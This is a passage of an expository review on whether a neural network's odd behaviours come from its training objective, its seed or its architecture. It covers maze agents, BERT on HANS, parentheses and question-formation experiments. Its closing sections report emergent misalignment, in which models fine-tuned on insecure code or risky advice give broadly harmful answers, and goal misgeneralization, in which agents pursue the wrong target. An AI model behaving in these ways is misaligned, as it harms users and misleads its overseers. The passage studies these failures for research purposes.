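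The agents' choices were fairly orderly. Shape usually mattered more than color, and agents often kept a preference from the first stage after training on a different goal in the second. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its pipeline alone, using 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 percent of the pairings with a clear preference, compared with 77.3 percent for a version that used only the last stage.

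Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their experiment can't establish that the pipeline matters much more than the seed. Any quirk due to the seed looks like an effect of the pipeline. They reply that the many similar pipelines serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. Accidents of individual runs should average out, so this is reasonable for broad trends such as the preference for shape, but it is less convincing for the effects of a particular pipeline.

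Brown and Young's results put a rough limit on the seed's influence. They measured prediction error on a scale where guessing that all outcomes are equally likely scores 0.368. The pipeline model scored 0.153 on pipelines held out from fitting, and a model fitted separately to each agent's own choices scored 0.092. The seed's effect on how an agent ranks the objects could account for at most about 0.061 of the error, the gap between the two models, and some of that gap must come from flaws in the pipeline model.

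This still doesn't show how much of the variance comes from the pipeline and how much from the seed. Part of the improvement over guessing reflects tendencies that all the agents shared, which are due to neither. The seed's share may not be small, because in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's similar mazes, the apparent preference for color over shape changed with the seed.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used several seeds for each condition. In one of its environments, a simulated mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of the maze, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. The experimenters changed the training objective by varying $\alpha$, the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

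With standard training, the agents generally went to the corner until $\alpha$ reached about 10 percent. In a second environment, where the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1 percent was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that select mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. With these methods, 1 percent was enough in the first environment too.

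They also prove that a low share allows training to produce the wrong goal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward can therefore end with such an agent whenever $\alpha\leq\varepsilon$. The proof shows only that this outcome is possible, but it does occur in the experiments, where changing the objective can also shift the average behavior a long way.

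Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot each average with a band of one standard error, which shows the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of the runs. With eight seeds, the standard deviation is about 2.8 ($\sqrt{8}$) times the standard error. Near the threshold, an average halfway between success and failure could mean that every mouse finds the cheese half the time, or that half the mice always find it and the rest never do. Telling these two cases apart would require the results of the individual runs.

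A modest addition to the design of Brown and Young would measure the seed's share directly. They could pick 30 of their 298 agents at random and train each again with a new seed. If $d_j$ is the difference in some behavior between the two runs of pipeline $j$, the variance due to the seed is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}=\frac{1}{2\times 30}\sum_{j=1}^{30} d_j^2.$$

This would take about 10 percent more training. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation due to the seed would run from 20 percent below the estimate to 34 percent above it.

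## What a wide spread shows, and what could also explain it

Suppose ten new runs reach the same training loss, but only some of them show the odd behavior, and they differ by more than test noise. Then the objective did not require the behavior, because some runs did equally well without it. If the behavior comes in degrees, this conclusion covers only the range over which the runs differ. The hundred BERT models got between 0 and 66 percent of the subject-object swaps right, so MNLI did not require a model to fail on all of them. But every model failed on at least a third, and we can't tell from the spread whether MNLI required that much reliance on word overlap.

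A wide spread also leaves open what did produce the behavior. There are four main possibilities:

- The runs found different solutions, and training reinforced whichever one each run found.
- The behavior is a byproduct, and nothing in training kept it the same from run to run.
- Some runs stopped before they had finished learning.
- The test turns tiny differences between runs into opposite answers.

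The most serious threats to the conclusion are unfinished training and an oversensitive test. If training stops too early, runs can look different even though they would soon have reached the same solution. An oversensitive test can make runs look different when they already share one.

### Averaging the weights of two models

If two runs have found different solutions, their weights should differ in a way that random jostling would not produce. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such a difference among the hundred BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned. They took two models at a time and mixed their weights:

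$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B.$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of the two models, and $\alpha$ sets the proportions, so $\alpha=0.5$ gives the plain average. Juneja and colleagues built mixtures in steps of one tenth and measured the loss of each on 512 held-out MNLI pairs. If the loss rises between the two models, there is a barrier, with height

$$\max_{0\leq\alpha\leq 1}\left[L(\theta_\alpha)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\right].$$

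They then sorted the models into two groups by a closely related measure, the highest barrier between any two points on the line. The sorting used only the loss on MNLI, but the groups also differed sharply on the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic fails.

| | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on the HANS pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |
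| Standard deviation on the HANS pairs | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

None of the 12 models scored above about 16 percent on these pairs, so neither group had mastered grammar. Models in the larger group tended to accept any complete clause from the premise, a shortcut that requires some grasp of sentence structure, while those in the smaller group treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

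The barriers suggest that the groups hold distinct solutions. If all the runs had found one solution and the seed had only added random variation to the weights around it, averaging two models would cancel some of that variation, and the average should do at least as well as either model. Juneja and colleagues saw this when they mixed the weights of models with similar HANS scores. When they mixed one of the five best models on HANS with one of the five worst, the loss rose in between, even though each model worked on its own.

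A barrier alone doesn't prove that two networks compute different things. For example, a network with two weights that outputs $w_1w_2x$ and should output $x$ can have the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give zero loss and identical outputs, but their average, $(0,0)$, has a loss of 1. Large networks have the same problem, because swapping two units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Juneja and colleagues tried to line up the units of different models and found that they already matched, as one might expect of models that started from the same pretrained BERT. The HANS scores also show that the groups answer differently.

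Juneja and colleagues connected a model from one group to a model from the other by a curved path along which the loss on MNLI hardly changed. So solutions in different basins can be connected by a low-loss path even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them.

Basins also explain only part of the spread. From the figures in the table, the variance in HANS accuracy between the groups and the variance within them are

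$$0.88\times 0.12\times(30.1-9.6)^2\approx 44,\qquad 0.88\times 11.0^2+0.12\times 3.3^2\approx 108.$$

A model's basin accounts for about 29 percent of the variance. Most of the rest is within the larger group, where models near the boundary behaved slightly more like those on the other side.

The half-point gap on MNLI is small, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within either group. If the training loss shows a similar gap, the bag-of-words solution is slightly worse, and those 12 runs are weak evidence that a good solution can ignore sentence structure, though they still show that training can get stuck in a worse solution.

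*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes a later experiment that located the difference inside the network. The experimenters took the ten best and ten worst of the hundred models on lexical overlap and attached the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. The stitched model lost almost no accuracy on MNLI when both parts came from the same group, but accuracy dropped significantly when they came from different groups, though only if the join fell in the last quarter of the network. The models seem to process sentences in much the same way until the last few layers. But the experiment left out the 80 models in the middle, so it can't show whether there are two kinds of model or a gradual range between two extremes.

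Other models may not have such basins. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI had barriers of similar height but formed no clear groups. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a forum post, attributes this to RoBERTa's longer pretraining. Even in BERT, the groups largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the new classifier by itself before fine-tuning the whole network. This first step brings every run to roughly the same starting point, so the classifier's random initial weights may have helped determine which basin a run entered.

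### Agents that found yellow through one color channel

A behavior can also vary because training did not constrain it at all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with an experiment in which Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, the agents went to the gem, so they seemed to be following color rather than shape.

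Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the mazes until a run took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, and trained more than 1,000 agents in all. They gave the first 100 agents 10 million training steps each, to make sure every run converged, and tested each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so an unusual preference was easy to tell from a failure to learn.

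An agent heading for one object sometimes runs into the other on the way. When the researchers made the second object invisible, an agent still touched it first about 20 percent of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80 percent of mazes as a full preference for it.

Most of the 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line and others to the gem. Most still navigated well. A general preference for color over shape would not depend on whether the line is red or green.

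The explanation lies in how the agents receive an image, as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so the yellow line showed up in both of those grids, and an agent could learn to find it through either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that agents using the red grid went to the yellow gem, because the green line doesn't appear in that grid, while agents using the green grid went to the green line. Both objects are bright in the green grid, and those agents presumably chose the line for its familiar shape.

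To test this, they removed the textured backgrounds, in which the three colors were unevenly distributed, and trained 100 new agents on plain black. The results for red and green lines then looked much more alike. About as many of these agents preferred the red line to the green line as the reverse, though many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines explained 56 percent of the variance in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The color channel therefore explains much of the variation, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

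Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. Test noise can't explain that preference, because the margin of error with 1,000 mazes is about 3 points. But the researchers had tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for anything unusual, so finding one agent unlike all the others isn't surprising.

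Training reinforced an agent's use of the red or the green grid, because using it led to reward, but it could not have reinforced the choice between a green line and a yellow gem, because no training maze offered that choice. A researcher can recognize such a byproduct by looking for an arbitrary feature of the solution that predicts the behavior across runs, and checking that runs with and without the behavior earn the same reward in training.

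### Runs that stopped too early

Runs with the same training loss may be at different stages of learning. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained a small network with 40 seeds to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The networks first memorized the training examples, so the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new sums rose. They learned to answer new sums correctly only later.

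The runs took very different amounts of time to converge. Hu and colleagues grouped them by how their weights changed early in training. One group of two runs converged after an average of about 1,810 epochs, a group of 34 after about 2,950, and a group of four after about 5,450. If training had stopped at epoch 4,000, most runs would have handled new sums and roughly four would not have, even though their training loss would have been almost the same. A researcher might then have mistaken the few slow runs for a second kind of solution.

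How soon a run learned to generalize was related to how much its weights shrank after it had memorized the examples. When training uses weight decay, the size of the weights is therefore worth comparing as well as the loss. Two networks with the same loss may not be equally stable if one has much larger weights that training is still shrinking.

The best way to check whether some runs are merely slow is to train them all for longer. If so, the runs that lack the behavior will acquire it, and few or none will lose it. Naomi Saphra, one of Juneja's coauthors, describes this worry about the BERT basins in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. If the models in the worse basin would eventually have left it, the team would have found only that some runs were slower than others.

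The team checked this with a hundred models they had fine-tuned to recognize duplicate questions. As training continued, some models near the boundary between the two basins moved into the larger one, but models near the center of either basin moved closer to that center. So some runs were trapped, while others just needed more training to reach the larger basin. The result may not fully apply to MNLI, because basins had much less to do with how a model generalized on the duplicate-question task. There, the two groups were only 1.2 points apart on the unfamiliar test and 0.7 points apart on the familiar one.

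Zhou and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each BERT run using 80 percent of HANS, then scored it on the rest. This should have narrowed the spread if it came only from stopping some runs at a bad moment. Average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 64.3 percent, but the standard deviation barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. On a test of numerical reasoning, the standard deviation fell more, from 3.49 to 2.64. Unlucky stopping points therefore explain little of the spread on HANS within the usual length of training, though the result could differ with much longer training.

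### A test on a decision boundary

A classifier calculates a probability for each possible answer and gives the most probable one. If two answers are almost equally likely on the test questions, a slight change in the probabilities can reverse nearly all the classifier's answers.

The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability a model gives to the correct answer. The log-odds are zero when $p$ is 50 percent. Suppose two runs have average log-odds of −0.3 and 0.3, and the log-odds on individual questions vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. The typical probabilities are close, at 43 and 57 percent, but if an answer counts as right when $p$ is above 50 percent, the first run gets about 0.1 percent of the questions right and the second gets 99.9 percent.

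Questions built from a single template are especially prone to this because they are similar. The answers to such questions tend to change together from run to run, as they did with the subject-object swaps. This could happen because the runs learned different rules, or because they learned nearly the same rule and fell on either side of a boundary.

Comparing log-odds instead of right and wrong answers can distinguish these cases. If the runs have similar log-odds but very different accuracy, scoring answers as right or wrong has magnified a small difference. Including questions with opposite correct answers also helps, because some runs may just answer "non-entailment" more often. For all three HANS heuristics, Juneja and colleagues found that models that did better on false hypotheses tended to do worse on true ones, so a general shift toward one answer probably contributes to the spread.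 To remove its effect, a researcher can subtract each run's average log-odds of "entailment" on false hypotheses from its average on true ones. A general shift changes both averages equally, so the difference stays the same.

The barriers between the BERT models can't come from such a shift alone. Two models that differ only in a constant added to the score for one answer have no barrier between them, because the usual classification loss is convex in that constant. A shift could explain more within the larger basin, where most of the variation lies.

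Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found two clusters of scores across seeds in models near the size at which they first become able to learn a skill. The clusters remained when the team measured loss, which changes smoothly, instead of accuracy. Their results also mean that the spread across seeds can depend on model size, so a larger model may have a different spread.

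### Removing the mechanism

After ruling out unfinished training and an oversensitive test, a researcher still has to decide whether the behavior is reinforced or a byproduct. One way is to remove the mechanism that produces it and see whether the training loss rises. They can remove it from the finished network, or train a new network while preventing it from forming. The two experiments can give different results, so together they distinguish four cases.

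| Effect of removing it from the finished network | Effect of preventing it throughout training | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Byproduct |
| Loss rises | Final loss is unchanged | Reinforced |
| Loss rises | Final loss is higher | Required, or nearly so |
| None | Final loss is higher | Useful early in training, then left over |

In the example of red squares and blue circles, removing color from the pictures raises the loss of a trained network that uses the color rule. But a network trained on gray pictures from the start learns the shape rule and reaches zero loss, so training reinforced the color rule without requiring it. Changing only the answer for blue squares never affects the loss, because none appear in training, so that answer belongs in the first row.

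Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, prevented a mechanism from forming in a real language model. BERT has components called attention heads, which control how much the network draws on other words when it processes a given word. During pretraining, some heads come to focus on grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for this to the loss:

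$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\gamma(i,j).$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is BERT's usual loss for guessing missing words, $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention between two grammatically linked words, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A negative $\lambda$ encourages the structure instead.

When they applied the penalty throughout training, $L_{\text{words}}$ stayed higher than normal, and the models never made the usual sudden improvement on a test of English grammar. This suggests that BERT needs the structure to reach its normal loss. The evidence isn't perfect, because the penalty discourages any head from attending strongly to grammatical neighbors, and those words would help even a model without specialized heads.

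Among models pretrained with different seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the amount of this structure and grammatical ability. Someone with only that result might have concluded the opposite, that the structure was a byproduct. But there may have been no correlation because every run had enough of the structure for grammar to develop. When Chen and colleagues encouraged the structure, grammar scores jumped before it had finished growing, which also suggests that a certain amount is enough.

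Removing a component from a trained network takes much less compute than retraining, but the result is harder to interpret. Other parts of the network may depend on the component, so removing it can raise the loss simply by disrupting them. Removing a comparable but unrelated component gives a baseline for this disruption. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes such a comparison at every checkpoint of Pythia-14M, a very small language model. The experimenters disabled attention heads that seemed to help the model with ambiguous words, and separately disabled other heads in the same layer. By the end of training, disabling the other heads had a similar effect.

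The timing of the removal also matters. Some units in image classifiers respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing this selectivity from the start of training made classifiers significantly worse, but suppressing it only from the fifth epoch on barely hurt their performance. The selective units therefore helped early in training and remained after they stopped being useful. A researcher who tested only the finished network would have taken them for a byproduct, even though training had once favored them.

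### Following the checkpoints

Checkpoints saved during training show when a behavior appeared. If it was already there in the untrained network, or appeared while the loss was flat, it probably didn't lower the loss. If it appeared just as the loss fell, it may have contributed to the drop.

In Chen and colleagues' normal BERT runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, whatever the seed. The grammatical attention structure appeared at the start of this drop, and the jump in grammar scores followed. To date such changes without relying on judgment, they looked for the sharpest upward bend in a measurement $f$:

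$$t^*=\arg\max_t\Big(\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]\Big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the checkpoints they compared. If a behavior appears in 2, 3, 4, 30, 60 and 62 percent of answers at six successive checkpoints, the formula puts its onset at the third.

Many things change in a network while its loss is falling, so a behavior that appears just as the loss drops in one run is only weak evidence that the two are connected. Comparing seeds gives a stronger test. If the behavior appears at step 20,000 in one run and 35,000 in another, and the drop in loss moves with it, the two are probably connected. The overall loss may be too coarse to show this. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a smooth loss curve hid sudden improvements in particular skills, which became visible only when the researchers calculated the loss separately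 for different kinds of example.

Even a perfect match in timing can't distinguish a useful rule from its side effects. When a network learns the color rule, its loss falls and it starts answering B for blue squares at the same moment. Only a removal test would show that this answer contributed nothing to the drop in loss. A researcher comparing checkpoints can also miss a real benefit. In Hu and colleagues' runs, the ability to handle new sums appeared long after the training loss had flattened, so someone who looked only at that loss might have dismissed the ability as a byproduct.

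### Saphra's case for training history

Saphra goes further, arguing that researchers often can't understand a network's behavior without studying how it developed. Her essay for The Gradient describes how Europeans once thought that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honored to have a guest. Without the theory of evolution, it would have been hard to see that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird. She thinks researchers who study only finished networks are prone to similar mistakes, which she calls "interpretability creationism." Her complaint is close to Gould and Lewontin's, since both are about people who see a feature and invent a use for it.

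She lists several ways a feature can mislead. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have mattered only because a later feature depended on it, as complex eyes depended on simpler light sensing. It may compete with another feature, or it may always have been a side effect. These possibilities can look the same at the end of training, but they should leave different traces in the checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, also lists distinguishing between competing explanations as a use of checkpoints.

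A finished network's answers depend only on its weights and its input, so someone who wants to know what one model will do can study that model directly. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the next run will behave the same way. Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, make a related point when they note that an account of the training process can apply to every model it produces, not just to one set of weights.

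Saphra writes that causal claims need interventions, not just history. Biologists, for example, expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to appear. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she defends variation between seeds as a research tool. If an internal structure and a behavior go together across many seeds, with everything else held constant, she thinks they are probably linked. But a structure can matter even when it is uncorrelated with the behavior, as the attention structure in BERT shows.

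The main obstacle is access. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share checkpoints from the middle of training, and that researchers even more rarely see more than one run of a large model. Researchers who rerun training themselves can avoid the problem by saving checkpoints from the start, including several from the first few percent of training.

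## What a narrow spread shows, and why byproducts can be universal

An odd behavior can appear in every new run even if training didn't select for it. The runs share their objective, training data, architecture and training settings, and fine-tuned models usually share their pretrained weights as well. The behavior may be a byproduct of something the runs share or of a trait that training favors in all of them.

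### A mistake that all hundred BERT models make

The passives in HANS are probably an example of a universal byproduct. All hundred BERT models nearly always labeled sentences like "The senators were helped by the managers" as entailing "The senators helped the managers." McCoy and colleagues did not count how many pairs in MNLI show that this inference is wrong, but any such pair must be among the 261 that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, and all 261 together have almost no effect on training accuracy.

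Training therefore hardly scored these sentences. It hardly scored the subject-object swaps either, yet the runs differed widely on those. So a lack of pressure from the objective doesn't always produce a wide spread. Something all the runs share must have led them to treat passives alike, but not the swaps.

Word order may explain why the failure on passives recurs across runs. HANS has five kinds of pairs on which the lexical overlap heuristic fails, and passives are the only kind in which the words of the hypothesis keep their order from the premise. Deleting "were" and "by" from the premise gives the hypothesis. The runs differ on the other four kinds, where the order changes. A run that becomes somewhat sensitive to word order can reject some of those pairs, but this sensitivity doesn't help with passives. This explanation is only a guess from the pattern of scores. If it is right, the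 failure on passives is a side effect of a shortcut that MNLI rewarded, and it recurs because every run learned some version of that shortcut.

BERT did well on HANS after training on similar examples, so neither its architecture nor its pretrained weights make the mistake unavoidable. But they could still make it the default. When the training data fit more than one behavior, an architecture or a pretrained model can lead every run to the same one, yet have no such effect once the data fit only one.

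### Opposite rules from the same training data

An experiment with strings of parentheses separates the objective from the architecture more cleanly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, trained networks to label each string true or false, using data that fit two rules equally well. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule labels a string true if

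$$o(n)=c(n).$$

The nesting rule also requires that

$$o(j)\geq c(j)\quad\text{for every } j,$$

so that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string found in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Yes |
| `((()` | False | False | Yes |
| `))((` | True | False | No |

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could label all of them correctly using either rule. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an order that broke the nesting rule.

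Li and colleagues compared LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, with transformers, the type of network that includes BERT. The LSTMs consistently learned the nesting rule, while the transformers learned different rules depending on their settings and seeds. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a longer paper on the same 270 transformers, gives the figures. Every transformer was at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings. On the test strings, a score of 100 percent means perfect nesting and 0 percent means perfect counting. The transformers' scores had one peak near 0 and a smaller one near 90, and 66 transformers scored exactly 0. Every LSTM scored above 60 percent, so none had learned to count, though some followed the nesting rule only roughly.

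The objective cannot explain why the LSTMs agree, because dozens of transformers satisfied it just as well by counting. The cause must be some difference between the LSTMs and the transformers. The most obvious difference is the design, but the LSTMs were also larger, with about 250,000 weights compared with 53,000 to 153,000 for the transformers.

All 60 one-layer transformers trained with weight decay also agreed with one another, but on the opposite rule, counting. Two-layer transformers trained with the same data, loss and weight decay leaned toward nesting. A researcher who saw complete agreement between runs might conclude that the task requires nesting if they had trained only LSTMs, or that it requires counting if they had trained only one-layer transformers with weight decay.

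The second researcher might be right in a limited sense. No one-layer transformer learned to nest, and if none can, then networks of that design have to count. But a network with a second layer does not need to. Training also did not select for the answer "true" to `))((` in any of these networks, since it included no strings of that kind. All 60 networks give that answer as a byproduct of the counting rule.

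Of the 30 one-layer transformers trained without weight decay, 18 gave almost identical answers to the test strings, labeling a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false if it began with a closing one. On the training data, this rule would get all the true strings right but only half of the false ones, for an accuracy of about 75 percent. The networks did much better than that on familiar strings, so they must have used another rule there. The researchers think the first-symbol rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. If so, most runs with these settings ended up judging new strings by a rule that would have failed in training.

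### Six types of network and a hundred runs of each

Linguists have long argued about why English-speaking children all learn the same rule for forming questions. To turn "My walrus can giggle" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front. A child could learn to move the auxiliary verb that belongs to the main verb, or just the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle," where the second wrongly produces "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the rules, yet they all learn the correct one. He concluded that the agreement must come from something within the children that they all share, not from what they hear.

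In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) gave neural networks the same problem. They used three types of recurrent network, which read a sentence one word at a time: simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and the related GRUs. They trained each type with and without attention, which let the network look back at earlier steps as it produced its output, and ran each of the six combinations 100 times with different initial weights. The training data contained 120,000 sentences but no questions of the kind that would distinguish the two rules. The researchers then tested which auxiliary each network put first in those questions.

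GRUs without attention chose the first auxiliary nearly 100 percent of the time. GRUs with attention strongly preferred the main auxiliary, though individual runs varied. Both were trained on the same data, so the near-perfect agreement among the plain GRUs depended on their design. Most LSTMs also chose the first auxiliary, but one of the hundred LSTMs with attention chose the main auxiliary almost every time. A researcher who trained only ten LSTMs with attention would probably have missed it and reported that they all agreed.

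In a later study with new networks, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, the same researchers traced part of the difference to a technical detail. A GRU keeps the numbers in its memory between −1 and 1, while those in an LSTM's memory can grow without limit. Unlimited values make it easier to count words, and counting may favor a rule based on word order. When the researchers limited the memory of LSTMs with one form of attention, the rate at which the typical run chose the main auxiliary rose from 5 to 43 percent. When they removed the limit from the matching GRUs, the rate fell from 78 to 54 percent. Someone choosing between the two designs for an ordinary task would not expect this detail to affect grammar.

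The kind of rule an architecture favors can also change with the task, so agreement between runs can depend on the combination of the two. LSTMs favored the rule based on structure for parentheses but the rule based on word order for questions. The GRUs that usually chose the main auxiliary in questions followed word order when they had to make verbs agree with their subjects.

Training data can override these tendencies. The 2020 study also trained GRUs, and networks built around each sentence's grammatical structure, on questions that did distinguish the rules. Both kinds of network learned whichever rule the data supported and put the right auxiliary first every time.

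Training data can change a behavior even when none of the examples test for it. In a second version of their 2018 experiment, McCoy, Frank and Linzen replaced auxiliaries such as "can" and "will" with "do" and "does," which must agree with their subjects. They still withheld the questions that distinguish the rules. All six types of network became more likely to choose the main auxiliary, presumably because agreement also depends on sentence structure.

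### A structure that comes with a rule but does not support it

A feature may also recur because it accompanies something that training favors, as large cells accompanied fitness in the glucose populations. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* gives an example from the transformers trained on parentheses. Some of their attention heads tracked the places where a string broke the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer transformers with at least one such head, 96 percent scored above 50 percent on the test strings. This might suggest that these heads carry out the nesting rule.

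To check, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string. Networks with heads that always attended to the violations got worse at nesting, while networks with heads whose focus depended on the final symbol got better. The second type of head had therefore been interfering with the rule it accompanied. The researchers suggest that these heads are spandrels, side effects of learning to nest, or that they do something useful on familiar strings and malfunction on others. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average.

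A correlation across seeds, no matter how reliable, therefore can't show that a structure produces a behavior. But a researcher who found one of these heads in a new transformer could still use the correlation to predict how the network would treat unfamiliar strings, without knowing what the head does.

### Emergent misalignment on two seeds

Emergent misalignment is a practical case where it matters whether agreement across seeds comes from the training objective. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning never scored answers to those questions, so the harmful answers are byproducts no matter how many seeds produce them. Researchers dispute why the change inside the model is so broad. Training might favor a general shift toward harmful behavior over a narrow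 one that affects only code, or the breadth might come from the starting model or from incidental features of the data.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the effect in 12 open models from four families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two seeds. Each copy then gave three completions for each of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would." Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if the insecure copy scored significantly lower than the secure copy, which controls for any harm that fine-tuning does in general.

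Two models showed the effect on both seeds, three on only one, and seven on neither. The table gives the extra misalignment in the insecure copies of the five models that showed the effect.

| Starting model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
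| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The three mixed results are weaker evidence of disagreement between seeds than they seem. All the differences in the table are positive, and the nonsignificant difference for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is larger than both significant differences for Qwen3-235B. A result can be significant for one seed and not for another even if the true effect is the same. The agreement between seeds in the other two models is also weak evidence, since two runs can agree even if most further runs would differ.

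The starting model probably matters more than the seed here. Both models with a consistent effect have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models generally showed more misalignment. The two DeepSeek models are a closer comparison because they share the same architecture and size, but the base version has not had the later training that makes a model an assistant. The base version's average effect was about half as large. With two seeds per model, though, both assistant runs would exceed both base runs one time in six by chance.

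### Does training favor the broad change?

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints from partway through fine-tuning. At the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant, the models had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average, ranging from 75 to 100 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the broad change is a product of overtraining. Misalignment came after the models had learned most of the task, which could still be early in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the task after only 8 of 40 steps, and misalignment appeared soon afterward.

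This timing suggests that a model can do the task well without becoming broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning GPT-4o at a much lower learning rate also supports this, since it reduced misalignment by about three-quarters while keeping 97.7 percent of the task performance. But neither result rules out that the broad change helped lower the training loss. A model that already writes insecure code nearly every time can still lower its loss by assigning that code higher probability. A gradual effect also becomes significant only some time after it begins, so the misalignment may have started earlier than it was detected.

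Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment increased as the training loss fell for most combinations of model and dataset. They then tested whether a model could fit the data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower loss and better alignment than the other. The largest such gap in alignment was small, and it shrank as they tested the models on more answers, as it would if the gaps were mostly noise.

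Zhang and colleagues found no equally good run that was clearly better aligned. They note that all their runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment. They tested only one model and one dataset, and changing the learning schedule may not be enough to move a run to a different minimum. Failing to find an alternative is much weaker evidence than finding one would be.

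A 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, gives further evidence that an alternative exists. It compared a broadly misaligned solution with one misaligned only on the narrow task, and found that the broad solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. This suggests that optimization favors the broad change even though the examples don't require it.

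These findings are more compatible than they may appear. If a narrow solution exists but is hard to reach, nearly all ordinary runs will miss it, whatever their learning schedule. Training would then reinforce the broad change without requiring it, and the runs would agree because of how gradient descent moves away from a particular starting model. If the effect is this easy to produce, it's harder to explain why Schreiber and Goldstein did not find it in seven models. The results may differ partly because they used insecure code and Zhang and colleagues used financial advice.

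### The format and length of the training data

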